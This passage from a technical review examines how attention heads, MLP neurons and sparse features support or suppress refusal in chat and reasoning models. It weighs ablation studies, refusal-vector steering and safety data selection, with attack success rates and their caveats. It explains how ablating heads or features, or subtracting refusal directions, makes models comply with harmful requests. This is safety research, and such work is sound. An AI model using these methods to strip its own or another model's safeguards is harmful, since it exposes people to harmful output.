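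*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition of harm separately from refusal, using one probe built from harmful and harmless requests and another built from harmful requests that the model either refused or answered. In Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the first probe separated harmful from harmless requests at every stage. On the second, refused and answered requests overlapped throughout the reasoning. If DeepSeek's distilled models behave the same way, their plateau reflects recognition of harm rather than a settled intention to refuse. That remains a guess, because the cliff study lists Qwen3 among the models with little or no fall.

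### Tracing the fall to single heads

The closing marker is the same in every reply, yet the score falls only on harmful prompts. The researchers infer that certain heads must carry specific information from the earlier text. This argument is weak because the score on harmless prompts is already low and cannot fall much further. The measurements on the heads themselves are better evidence.

For head $h$ in layer $i$, they computed the vector $\Delta h_{i,h}$ that the head adds to the residual stream at the token where the score falls, with all other heads of the layer set to zero. They fed this vector to the probe without the final squashing step:

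$$s_{i,h} = W^{\top} \Delta h_{i,h} + b .$$

For a probe with $W = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, a head that writes (1, 0) scores 1.5 and pushes towards refusal, while one that writes (−1, 1) scores −3.5 and pushes against it. A head that writes nothing scores −0.5, so the neutral score is $b$ rather than zero, but $b$ doesn't affect the ranking. Unlike Huang and colleagues' score, this one keeps its sign, but both cover only what a head writes directly.

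Most heads scored near neutral. A small number, scattered across the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal, and the study calls them refusal suppression heads.

### Removing the suppression heads

The researchers then zeroed the output of these heads and tested the models on requests from JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 4 to judge the replies. Removing 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The distilled 8B Llama and 7B Qwen answered 32.0% and 31.2% of JailbreakBench requests when intact, so their rates on that set fell by more than 20 percentage points. With 10% of heads removed, the probe's refusal score more than doubled.

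It is unclear what the 3% refers to. The abstract mentions 3% of the suppression heads, but in the description of the experiment, 1%, 3% and 10% are cutoffs for deciding which heads count as suppressors. Three percent of all heads would be about 31 heads in the Llama-based model and 24 in the 7B Qwen-based one, while 3% of the suppression heads, already a small group, could be one or two.

The main side effect of ablating too many heads is that replies may break down, so the researchers generated replies only at the 1% and 3% cutoffs and used the 10% cutoff only for probe scores. They also rescaled the activations after ablation to keep their size stable. If rescaling enlarges the remaining heads' outputs, some of the gain may come from those larger outputs and not from removing heads.

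The goal here is a lower attack success rate, so gibberish that Llama Guard labels safe could be mistaken for improved safety. The paper also equates the refusal rate with one minus the attack success rate, which counts every reply without harmful content as a refusal. Llama Guard seemed to make the opposite error in Chu and colleagues' tests, so the bias could go in either direction.

The paper does not report a control that ablates random heads or a test of the ablated models' general abilities. The researchers acknowledge that activations mix signals for many tasks, so an ablation may harm other abilities, and that models partly compensate for missing heads.

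The ablation also affects more than the fall, because it scales a head's output at every token, while the score used to select the head measures only one position near the end. The ablated model may write different reasoning, perhaps with clearer objections to the request, and refuse for that reason. Switching the heads off only at the closing tokens, with the original reasoning held fixed, would isolate the fall that the paper is meant to explain.

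### Choosing training examples by the size of the fall

Since ablation needs special software and may harm other abilities, the researchers turned the finding into a way of choosing training data, Cliff-as-a-Judge. For each training prompt they took the probe's score on the plateau, $I$, and its score at the end, $I'$, and computed the misalignment score

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I' .$$

A prompt whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, and one whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.85 gets 0.05. The method keeps only the prompts with the largest falls and fine-tunes the model on safe replies to them. The rationale is that a model that already recognises harm needs only a few examples to learn to act on that recognition.

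The full training set contained 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The table compares the resulting models. Each cell lists the 8B Llama-based model first and the 7B Qwen-based model second. The middle columns show attack success rates, and MMLU-Pro is a hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Selection | Examples | JailbreakBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
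| No fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
| Largest falls | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

With 700 examples (1.75% of the set), the models became nearly as safe as with all 40,000 and lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The rates in the table run from 3% to 6%, which falls slightly short of the figure given in the paper's introduction, below 5% from 1.3% of the data.

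The table has no row for 700 random examples, so it doesn't show that the selected examples are useful because of the size of the fall. A small set may be enough however one picks it. Yang, Yu and colleagues tested STAR-1, an earlier method that trains on about 1,000 examples and doesn't use the cliff probe, on the same two models. It lowered the attack success rate on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, from 37.3% to 0.3% on one model and from 49.2% to 0.2% on the other. It also made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests, an effect that the cliff paper doesn't report for its own method.

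Even if the selected examples clearly outperformed random ones, this would be little evidence that heads cause the fall, because the selection uses only the probe's scores and would work equally well if MLPs caused it.

### A fall at the start of the reasoning

In the same distilled models, Yang, Yu and colleagues locate the loss of refusal at the first token the model writes, at the start of its reasoning rather than the end. They measured it with vectors taken from ordinary chat models of the same families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each chat model they picked 200 heads that an attribution method linked to refusal, about a fifth of all heads in the Llama model and a quarter in the Qwen model. They ablated all 200, recorded how each layer's contribution to the residual stream changed, and took the opposite of that change as the layer's refusal vector. They used ablation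 only to get these vectors, and they don't report whether it stopped the chat models from refusing.

The vectors also worked in the reasoning models. Adding them lowered the attack success rate of the Llama-based model on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%. The researchers then measured how far each token's activations pointed along the vectors, averaged over layers. On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' values stayed fairly close to those of their chat counterparts until the end of the prompt, then dropped below them at the first generated token.

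Forcing that token to be "Safety" cut the attack success rate on StrongReject from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. The start of the reasoning clearly affects the outcome, but a low score there doesn't determine it, since these models open with "Okay" even when they later refuse. The Llama-based model's score also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts.

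The two accounts are compatible if the signal can weaken at both transitions, from prompt to reasoning and from reasoning to answer. The two methods are also suited to different token positions. A vector from a chat model represents the state just before an apology, and a reasoning model is seldom in that state at its first token. The cliff probe was trained on activations at the end of the reasoning and may be less reliable on earlier tokens.

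### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning span

Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the user switch reasoning off. The prompt then ends with only a blank line between the markers that normally enclose the chain of thought. Yan and colleagues compared the two modes on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. With reasoning on, the share of harmful replies rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in Qwen3-4B and from 7.6% to 23.1% in Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics also rose, from 8.3% to 35.1%.

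To find heads behind the difference, Yan and colleagues looked at where each head of Qwen3-4B attends just before the model writes its first token. Head 10-16, for example, attends mainly to the word "assistant" in the prompt when reasoning is on and to the empty span when it is off. They call the heads that make this shift on harmful requests "refusal attention heads". Those that shift on the most requests are concentrated in the lower layers. The researchers suggest that by attending to the empty span, these heads reduce the model's tendency to rationalise the request, which makes refusal easier.

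However, the selection doesn't depend on refusal. The span exists only when reasoning is off, so any head that favours recent formatting tokens will shift attention to the span, whatever the request.

Yan and colleagues then ablated the outputs of the selected heads with reasoning off. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in each layer, which rules out the possibility that ablating any early heads would have the same effect. The refusal score at the empty span fell below its level under random ablation. This score is the share of test requests whose activations pass a threshold on the refusal probe. The paper describes the result as a reduced refusal rate, but it reports only this probe measure for the heads, so the result doesn't show whether the model answered any additional harmful requests.

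The same paper does measure behaviour for individual neurons in the MLPs. Switching off neurons that respond strongly when the model refuses raised the share of harmful replies by 13.3 percentage points on average, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Accuracy on mathematics also fell by 18.2 points when the refusal-related neurons were switched off, against 7.3 for random neurons. The researchers could have run the same behavioural test on the heads, and the neuron results show why the heads need it, along with a check on general ability.

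Yan and colleagues chose the heads by what a later token reads from the empty span, but the score fell at the span itself. Since a later token can't change the activations at an earlier one, the heads must have affected the score through what they do at or before the span. The experiment is evidence that these heads contribute to the refusal signal, but it doesn't test the proposed mechanism, in which a later token attends to the span.

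Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe while barely changing the attention pattern. After training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-4B gave harmful replies 8.7 percentage points more often, and the average probe score at the empty span in the later layers fell by 44%. The heads still shifted attention to that span on nearly as many requests (0.8% fewer). The training probably weakened the heads' output or the layers that use it.

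### Opposite effects on refusal

Ablating a suppression head should make refusal more likely, and ablating an empty-span head should make it less likely. Ablating a group that contains both kinds can hide their effects.

Suppose a model refuses when its score is above zero. One head contributes +3, another contributes −4, and everything else contributes a fixed +3, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. Deleting the first head lowers the score to −1, and the model complies. Deleting only the second raises it to 6, which makes the refusal firmer. Deleting both gives 3, so the model still refuses, and an experimenter who tested only the pair would conclude that neither head matters.

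Non-reasoning models also have heads that work against refusal. The continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b-chat have this effect under jailbreak prompts, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports a case without an attack. The study uses multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B often refuses these questions when it has to answer in its own words, but almost never when it has to pick A, B, C or D.

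The researchers ranked heads by how much they directly promote the four answer letters, then ablated the top ten on questions that the model usually refuses in open-ended form. In Llama, the average probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, while the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal, such as "I", rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers barely changed either probability. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Even in Llama, the correct letter remained far more likely than a refusal, so the ablation revived the refusal signal but did not make the model refuse.

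These heads can lower the probability of refusal without writing anything against it, because probabilities add up to one and raising the answer letters lowers everything else. Suppose the four letters together have a probability of 0.97 and a refusal opening has 0.0075. If ablation weakens all four letters equally, until their total is 0.81, the correct letter falls from 0.77 to 0.64. The total for all other tokens rises from 0.03 to 0.19, and the refusal opening rises in proportion, to 0.048. This is close to the measured change.

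The suppression heads in reasoning models could work in the same way. The cliff probe learned to tell refusals from ordinary helpful answers, so any head that helps the model begin a helpful answer will score as suppressing refusal. Ablating such a head might make the model refuse more harmful requests and also make it less ready to answer harmless ones. Measuring refusals on harmless requests after the ablation would distinguish a head that suppresses refusal from one that helps start answers.

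## Experiments in which removing heads left refusal in place

Refusal can survive the removal of heads when heads with opposite effects mask each other, but also for other reasons. The most systematic null result is in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, where Kwon searched Qwen2.5-1.5B for a small set of attention heads responsible for refusal and found none. Kwon set each of the model's 336 heads (28 layers of 12) to zero in turn, for the whole reply, and the refusal rate never changed.

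### Checking that the ablation worked

An unchanged refusal rate could also mean that the code ablates nothing. Kwon first checked this by removing all the attention in layer 12, but the model still refused every request, so the check could not rule out broken code. Kwon then compared the model's scores for every possible next token with and without the ablation. Zeroing a single head moved the list of scores by a distance of about 23, and removing layer 12's attention moved it by about 123, so the ablations did change the output even though the model kept refusing.

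A distance of 23 could reflect only a small change in each token's score. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so if the change were spread evenly, each score would move by only $23/\sqrt{152{,}000}$, or about 0.06. The check shows that the code worked, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to complying.

Kwon also zeroed each head in the correct place, before the output matrix mixed it with the others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared this ablation with the faulty one that zeroes a slice of the mixed output. The two methods gave almost uncorrelated head scores (r = 0.057) and had none of their top five heads in common.

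Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the outputs of up to five heads barely affected refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) report that zeroing up to 20 heads ranked as safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models.

### The standard for a selective effect

By Kwon's standard, an intervention selectively removes refusal only if the model coherently answers harmful requests it previously refused, without comparable damage to its behaviour on harmless requests. Removing the first layer's attention from Qwen did not meet this standard, because the model produced nonsense instead of refusals.

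Few of the positive results in this literature fully meet the standard. For example, neither Zhou and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report how well their ablated models write long answers to harmless requests.

The standard can also miss heads that contribute to refusal. Refusal might depend on a head that helps the model recognise the topic of any request. Ablating that head would damage harmless answers too, so the result would fail the standard. Failing the standard is therefore stronger evidence against a dedicated refusal head than against one that also serves other tasks.

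Kwon repeated a coarser search in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model with 40 layers, removing attention from one layer at a time on 16 requests that the intact model refused. Only removing attention from the input layer lowered the refusal rate by at least 0.3, from 1.00 to 0.69. It also made the replies less coherent. Their ratio of distinct tokens was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the model's replies in another test, so some of the lost refusals were probably garbled text.

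With 16 requests, a fall to 0.69 means that five refusals disappeared, the fewest that would pass the 0.3 cutoff. A layer whose removal ended four refusals would not have counted. Kwon describes the other 39 layers as near the ceiling, which suggests smaller effects, but the test could not have detected a modest effect.

### What a refusal rate of 100% can hide

The Qwen search measured whether the model refused each request, and the intact model always did. Suppose the intact model begins its reply with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.95, and ablating one head lowers this to 0.60 and raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.35. Because Kwon always took the most probable token, the model would still begin every reply with "I", and the refusal rate would stay at 100%. Ablating a second head of the same kind might then make the model comply.

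*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives an example of how large a change such a rate can miss. GPT-2 small completed a simple copying task correctly 99.5% of the time. Ablating one of its five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Accuracy can stay near its ceiling despite a change of that size because the right word may still be the most probable.

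The Qwen result therefore shows that no single head is necessary for refusal in that model, though individual heads may still contribute to it. Measuring the gap between refusal-token and compliance-token scores after each ablation would give a graded measure of each head's effect from the same runs. The search also left out MLP neurons and sparse features, so refusal could still have a compact basis there. It may also have a compact basis in the residual stream, since removing a single direction eliminated refusal in the larger Qwen2.5-7B in Reblitz-Richardson's tests.

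### Other components take over

The best-known case of heads replacing one another comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled all of them at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying the name.

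The researchers picked out the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four had behaved much like name movers all along, while the others had behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names. The researchers suspected that dropout during training had caused this redundancy. Huang and colleagues later used the same idea to spread refusal over more heads.

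*The Hydra Effect* extended the observation to whole layers, where a later layer appears to take over the function of an ablated one. As a result, two natural measures of a component's importance, its direct contribution to the answer and the change in the answer when it is removed, agree much less than one would expect. A head may therefore write strongly along the refusal direction without being necessary for refusal.

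*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing the two quantities. If a head adds $\mathrm{DE}$ to the score of the right token directly, and ablating it changes that score by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{self-repair} \approx \Delta + \mathrm{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the result is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so later components made up 0.3 of the loss. If the score fell by 0.9 instead, the result would be −0.4, which the study calls downstream breakage because later components do worse than before the ablation.

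Removing a head may reduce refusal only slightly even if no other head takes over its role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair is a coupling already present in the intact model, in which some heads write against the output and oppose it less when the main component writes less. Suppose a main head writes +4 towards refusal, an opposing head always writes minus half of that, and everything else contributes +1, for a total of 3. Deleting the main head also reduces the opposing head's contribution to zero, so the total falls to 1. The drop is 2 rather than 4, although no other head has taken over the main head's role.

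The two accounts make different predictions about a second ablation. If backup heads sustain refusal, removing them along with the main head should end it. If counterweights explain the small drop, removing them too should change nothing, because they already write nothing once the main head is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found evidence for real backups in GPT-2's name task. After the researchers removed the name movers, the contribution of the known backup heads rose to 1.68, against 0.39 for the remaining heads, and matched random heads stayed roughly flat. No study described so far has run this second ablation on refusal heads.

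### Dormant refusal features

A study of features rather than heads gives more direct evidence of redundancy in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 861 harmful requests. These networks break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

For each request, they collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and ablated increasing numbers of them until the model complied. They then discarded features whose ablation hardly changed the probability of the reply beginning with "I". Ablating the remaining features made Llama answer 70% of the requests and Gemma 33%, according to a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. The selection left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

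Prakash and colleagues found that many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests they had been selected for. Leaving these features out of the ablation still lowered the number of successes from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then help to restore refusal unless they are ablated too.

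Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and only five in Gemma. The search chose features separately for each request and tested them on that same request, so the success rates don't describe one fixed set of features.

In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on the prompt's system tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token can't attend to the request, which comes after it, so its activations are the same whether the request is harmful or harmless. The features that became active there can't be responding to harm. Some of them may just reflect the damage that the ablation did to the first token.

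The dormant features could still matter for refusal, because later tokens read from the first one. Prakash and colleagues tested this by forcing those features to high values on the first token and making harmless requests. At moderate values, Gemma described meditation as harmful, and at larger values it refused to discuss it. Llama only repeated the word "no", which could be a weak tendency to refuse or just degraded output.

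The results show that a refusal can depend on parts of a model that are inactive until something else is missing. They don't show that attention heads are those parts, because the features describe the residual stream, which both heads and MLPs write to. The features also vary between sparse autoencoder training runs, and Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of them recur with a different random seed.

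### Silencing a head or corrupting it

Redundancy explains why silencing a head may do nothing, but it doesn't by itself explain why Zhou and colleagues could stop most of Llama-2-7b-chat's refusals by flattening one head's attention. Backup heads may become active only when the main head's output is missing, not when it is blurred. In that case the main head does carry information that refusal needs, but silencing it doesn't reveal this because the backup heads compensate. If the head is instead normally idle, its blurred output disrupts later computation, and the result would show where the network is easy to disrupt but not where refusal is computed.

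*Every Ablation Is a Dose* usefully compares zeroing and other replacements on a single scale of how much of a component's signal remains. Zeroing leaves none, and mean replacement sets the amount to a typical value. Uniform attention may not fit on this scale, because it can change the direction of what the head writes as well as the amount.

The number of heads ablated also matters. Huang and colleagues weakened refusal by deleting the outputs of dozens of heads, and Frank did so with ten. Redundancy could explain this, because a large enough group will include the backup heads. General damage to the model could also explain it, and neither experiment included a control that measured how ablating random heads affects behaviour.

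### Heads selected by where they attend

Some rankings may pick the wrong heads because they use attention weights, which show where a head reads from but not how much it writes. A head that gives the harmful word a weight of 0.9 but reads a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a head with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. A ranking by attention would place the first head higher, even though ablating it would change very little.

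*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* cites Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights are often uncorrelated with how much each input matters to the prediction. Among the safety studies, Chu and colleagues used a detection score that depends only on attention, and in Llama-3 swapping the outputs of the heads it selected explained just 0.7% of the refusal heads' gap. Yan and colleagues also chose heads by a shift in attention. Both kinds of head may well carry information about the request, but if ablating them left refusal in place, that would be as much evidence against the ranking as against the idea that heads support refusal.

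This explanation can't account for the Qwen search, because Kwon tested every head instead of ranking them. The search couldn't have missed a single head whose removal disables refusal, though it could have missed a group of heads that must be removed together.

### Models, prompts and judges

Refusal is probably more distributed in some models than in others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that ablating heads specific to knowledge-based refusals produced a different pattern in the fine-tuned Gemma model, where the measured signal on unsafe requests rose. The study suggests that refusal may be more distributed in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen versions. Prakash and colleagues also obtained a much longer feature list for Gemma than for Llama, which fits this, but they searched up to 200 features per layer in Gemma and far fewer in Llama,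 so the lengths aren't directly comparable.

Model size doesn't obviously explain the null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head is about 0.3% of the heads in that model and 0.1% in Llama-2-7b-chat, so losing one should, if anything, matter more in Qwen. The prompt format probably matters somewhat, but even the smaller effect that Zhou and colleagues measured with Llama's official format would have been easy to see in Qwen.

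Keyword judging probably did not cause the null results, because it counts gibberish as compliance and so tends to overstate the effect of removing heads. It would miss a real loss of refusal only if the ablated model still apologized and then answered the request. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether this happened.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The studies differ in model, method, prompt and judge, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. A single experiment could keep the prompts and judges the same while varying the model and method. It would apply both output ablation and uniform-attention ablation to every head in turn in Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using each model's own chat format. It would choose heads on one set of requests and test them on another. Judges would rate replies to harmful and harmless requests for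 coherence as well as content, and random heads from the same layers would be the control.

If making a head's attention uniform in Qwen produced coherent harmful answers and left harmless answers intact, the ablation method would explain why the Qwen and Llama results disagree. If it had no effect for any head, the disagreement would reflect a difference between the models. If it stopped refusals only by making the answers incoherent, the Llama result would need to be rechecked with the same judges.

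Two further interventions on head 2-26 of Llama-2-7b-chat would show why making the head's attention uniform stops refusal. The first, activation patching, replaces the head's output with the output it produces on a matching harmless request. The second, following *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroes the head, finds the heads whose contribution to refusal rises as a result, and zeroes those too.

| Role of the head | Zero the head | Give it its output from a harmless request | Zero it and its backups |
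|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the signal, and backups start when its output is missing | refusal stays | refusal falls | refusal falls |
| Carries the signal, and backups are always active | refusal stays | refusal stays | refusal falls |
| Has no part in refusal | refusal stays | refusal stays | refusal stays |

In existing experiments, deleting a few heads' outputs left refusal in place, which fills in the first column of predictions fairly well. In the last two rows, losing the head's signal can't explain why uniform attention stops refusal, so the abnormal vector must be responsible. Only the first row would support the view that uniform attention stops refusal by depriving the model of information about harm.

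## Do the studies find the same heads?

If head 2-26 of Llama-2-7b-chat carries information needed for refusal, other ways of searching the same model should find it or heads that depend on it. Agreement would be good evidence that it does, because the methods have different weaknesses. The main scoring methods measure different things, often at different tokens, and the researchers then disabled the heads in different ways.

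| Study | What the score measures | Token position | Ablation | Heads removed | Judge | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, per request | Change in next-token probabilities when the head is ablated | Last prompt token | Uniform attention or output | 1–5, new for each request | Keyword list | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b |
| Zhou and colleagues, whole dataset | Change in last-layer activations when the head is ablated | Presumably last prompt token | Uniform attention or output | 1–5, fixed | Keyword list | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b |
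| Huang and colleagues | Size of the head's output along the refusal direction | Last prompt token | Output | Up to 200, new for each request | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen, Qwen2 |
| Chu and colleagues, detection heads | Extra attention to the word that makes a request harmful | Last prompt token | Output | 1–5% of heads | None (measured what refusal heads write) | Six chat models, including Llama-2 |
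| Chu and colleagues, refusal heads | Head's output along the refusal direction | All tokens of the answer | Output, together with detection heads and neurons | 1–5% of components | Llama Guard | The same six |
| Yin and colleagues | Head's output along the refusal direction traced back to its layer | End of the prompt | Pushes the head against refusal | Up to 62 | Not named | Llama-2, two sizes of Llama-3 |
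| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Head's contribution to a refusal classifier | Near the end of the reasoning | Output | Heads within a 1% or 3% cutoff | Llama Guard 4 | Reasoning models |
| Kwon | Refusal rate when the head is ablated | Whole reply | Output | 1 | Keyword list | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Only Kwon's search, and the scan in which Zhou and colleagues ablated all 1,024 heads of Llama-2 one at a time, ranked heads by the model's behavior. The other methods use substitutes that take less compute. The scores from Zhou and colleagues reflect how much the rest of the network changes when a head changes, Huang and colleagues measure what a head writes, and the detection score from Chu and colleagues measures where a head reads. A head can score high on one of these measures and low on the others.

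### Why only some models can be compared

Head numbers can't be compared between separately trained models. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the matrices of heads 3 and 26 in one layer of Llama-2 would not change any prediction. Which head gets which number depends on the random initialization, so head 2-26 of Llama-3 is no more likely to correspond to head 2-26 of Llama-2 than any other head in that layer. Across model families, researchers can compare only what heads do and roughly how deep in the network they are.

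Models fine-tuned from the same base model keep its head numbering, so comparing heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna makes sense. Llama-2-7b-chat is the best model for comparing results between research groups because so many of them studied it.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two lists of heads can have members in common by accident. If someone draws $k_1$ and $k_2$ heads at random from a model with $N$ heads, the expected number in common and the probability of having none in common are

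$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shared}] = \frac{k_1 k_2}{N}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \binom{N-k_1}{k_2} \Big/ \binom{N}{k_2}.$$

If two studies each picked ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat at random, their lists would share about 0.1 heads on average (100/1,024). They would share at least one head about 9% of the time and two or more about 0.4% of the time. One shared head is therefore weak evidence that the studies agree, while two or three would be hard to explain by chance.

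Longer lists share more heads by chance, so they need more overlap to show agreement. Two random lists of fifty heads share 2.4 on average. Chance overlap also rises when both lists come from the same layers, which can easily happen because many scores favour a particular part of the network. Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from the same seven layers, which hold 224 heads, share 0.45 heads on average and at least one 37% of the time. A fairer baseline keeps the number of heads that each list takes from each layer and randomises which heads they are.

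### The lists for Llama-2-7b-chat

Zhou and colleagues single out head 2-26. Huang and colleagues name eleven heads, all in layer 10 or later, and 2-26 is not among them. Four of the eleven (12-0, 12-1, 16-0 and 16-30) ranked in the top fifty for all 50 of their requests, and the other seven were among the top eight for their example prompt.

This is weak evidence of disagreement, because the four recurring heads are examples from longer lists, and 2-26 could still be among the top fifty for some requests. Finding it there would not be strong evidence of agreement either, since a random list of fifty heads includes any given head about 5% of the time.

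The refusal score from Chu and colleagues is most similar to the one from Huang and colleagues, since both project a head's output onto a refusal direction, so these two lists of heads should agree most, if any do. But Chu and colleagues describe their heads by layer range and share of the model, not by number, so a direct comparison would require their published code. The top 3% in Llama-2 is about 31 heads. A random list of that size would share 1.5 heads on average with a random top fifty, or three if both came from the later half of the network.

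Other studies of this model can be compared only by layer. Arditi and Obeso's six heads, which could trigger refusal when copied into a harmless request, lie in layers 5 to 10. Of the eleven heads that Huang and colleagues name, only 10-26 is in that range. Part of the difference may come from token position, because Arditi and Obeso measured at the first token of the marker that closes the user's message. A head that writes its signal there may write nothing at the last prompt token.

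At least 13 of the 20 heads that Yin and colleagues found suppressed under jailbreaks are in layers 0 to 3, which include 2-26. Those layers have 128 heads, so a randomly chosen one would be on the list about one time in ten. Finding 2-26 on the list would therefore modestly support the result of Zhou and colleagues, and its absence would count only slightly against it.

Two studies name their top heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, and they have none in common. This is weak evidence that the methods disagree, because each study names only a few heads from a much longer list, and such small selections can easily fail to overlap. Computing all the scores on the same requests in the same prompt format would be a simple way to settle the question.

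### Overlap within a study

Comparisons within single studies provide better evidence, and some of it is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat twice with the same dataset-level score, once using uniform-attention ablation and once using output ablation. They describe the overlap between the two top-ten lists as minimal, so changing only the ablation method replaced nearly the whole list.

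They also found that uniform attention selected fairly consistent heads from one dataset to another, while the heads selected with output ablation varied more. They take this as support for their view that uniform attention finds the heads that extract essential information. A more mundane explanation is that output ablation of a few heads hardly affects refusal in this model, so it ranks heads by small effects, and their order can easily change between datasets.

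Noise can't fully explain the output-ablation scores, however. On the MaliciousInstruct requests, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna shared many top-ranked heads under either ablation method. Pure noise would not rank many of the same heads highly in both models, so the scores must reflect something real about how these heads handle those requests, though not necessarily refusal.

The overlap between the two models is also weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because any score that depends on the weights and the prompts will rank the heads of two sibling models similarly. The informative control would be to rank the heads of the base model, Llama-2-7b, which nobody has trained to refuse. The dataset-level score needs only activations, so it works there too. If head 2-26 also ranked first in the base model, the ranking would reflect a property that existed before safety training, and it would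 be unclear whether that property has anything to do with harm.

Chu and colleagues tested stability differently. They drew five random subsets, each with 80% of their 51 prompt pairs, selected the top 3% of refusal heads from each, and compared the lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average overlap ranged from 0.790 in Guanaco to 0.974 in Llama-3, with 0.936 in Llama-2. Two lists of 31 heads share about 30 heads at an overlap of 0.936 and about 27 at 0.790. Random lists of this length would score around 0.015. The refusal directions computed from the subsets were also nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.92.

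This is a mild test, though. Each subset has about 41 of the 51 pairs, so any two share at least 31 pairs and usually about 33, and their lists would be expected to overlap heavily. Comparing two halves with no pairs in common would be stricter, and using a new set of prompts written by someone else would be stricter still. The published figures cover refusal heads and safety neurons but not detection heads, which are the most likely to depend on the prompts because their score comes entirely from attention to particular words.

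### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

A method can return the same heads on every sample of prompts because those heads matter for refusal or because the method has the same bias each time, and resampling the prompts can't distinguish the two. For example, ranking heads by layer number would give a Jaccard overlap of exactly 1 on any set of prompts, but it would be useless. The real scores have subtler biases. The refusal score from Chu and colleagues grows with the length of the layer's refusal direction, which may favour late layers on every subset. The score from Huang and colleagues favours heads that write a large constant vector, whatever the request.

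Different methods are less likely to agree by accident, because their biases differ. Agreement would be especially convincing between a score based on what heads write to the residual stream and one based on what happens when the heads are removed, but the published lists offer the least evidence on that comparison. The two ablation methods of Zhou and colleagues come closest to such a test, and they mostly disagree.

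### How an early head and a middle-layer head could both matter

Two studies can also list different heads and both be right. Suppose an early head collects information about the request and writes a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. Four middle-layer heads read that vector, and each writes 0.75 along the refusal direction, for a total of 3. The model refuses when the total is above 1.

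The early head has a projection score of zero and the four middle heads score 0.75 each, so a ranking like that of Huang and colleagues finds only the middle heads. A search that ablates one head at a time would find only the early head, because removing it takes the total to 0 and the model complies. Removing any one middle head leaves 2.25, and the model still refuses. Neither method would find all five heads, although they belong to the same route.

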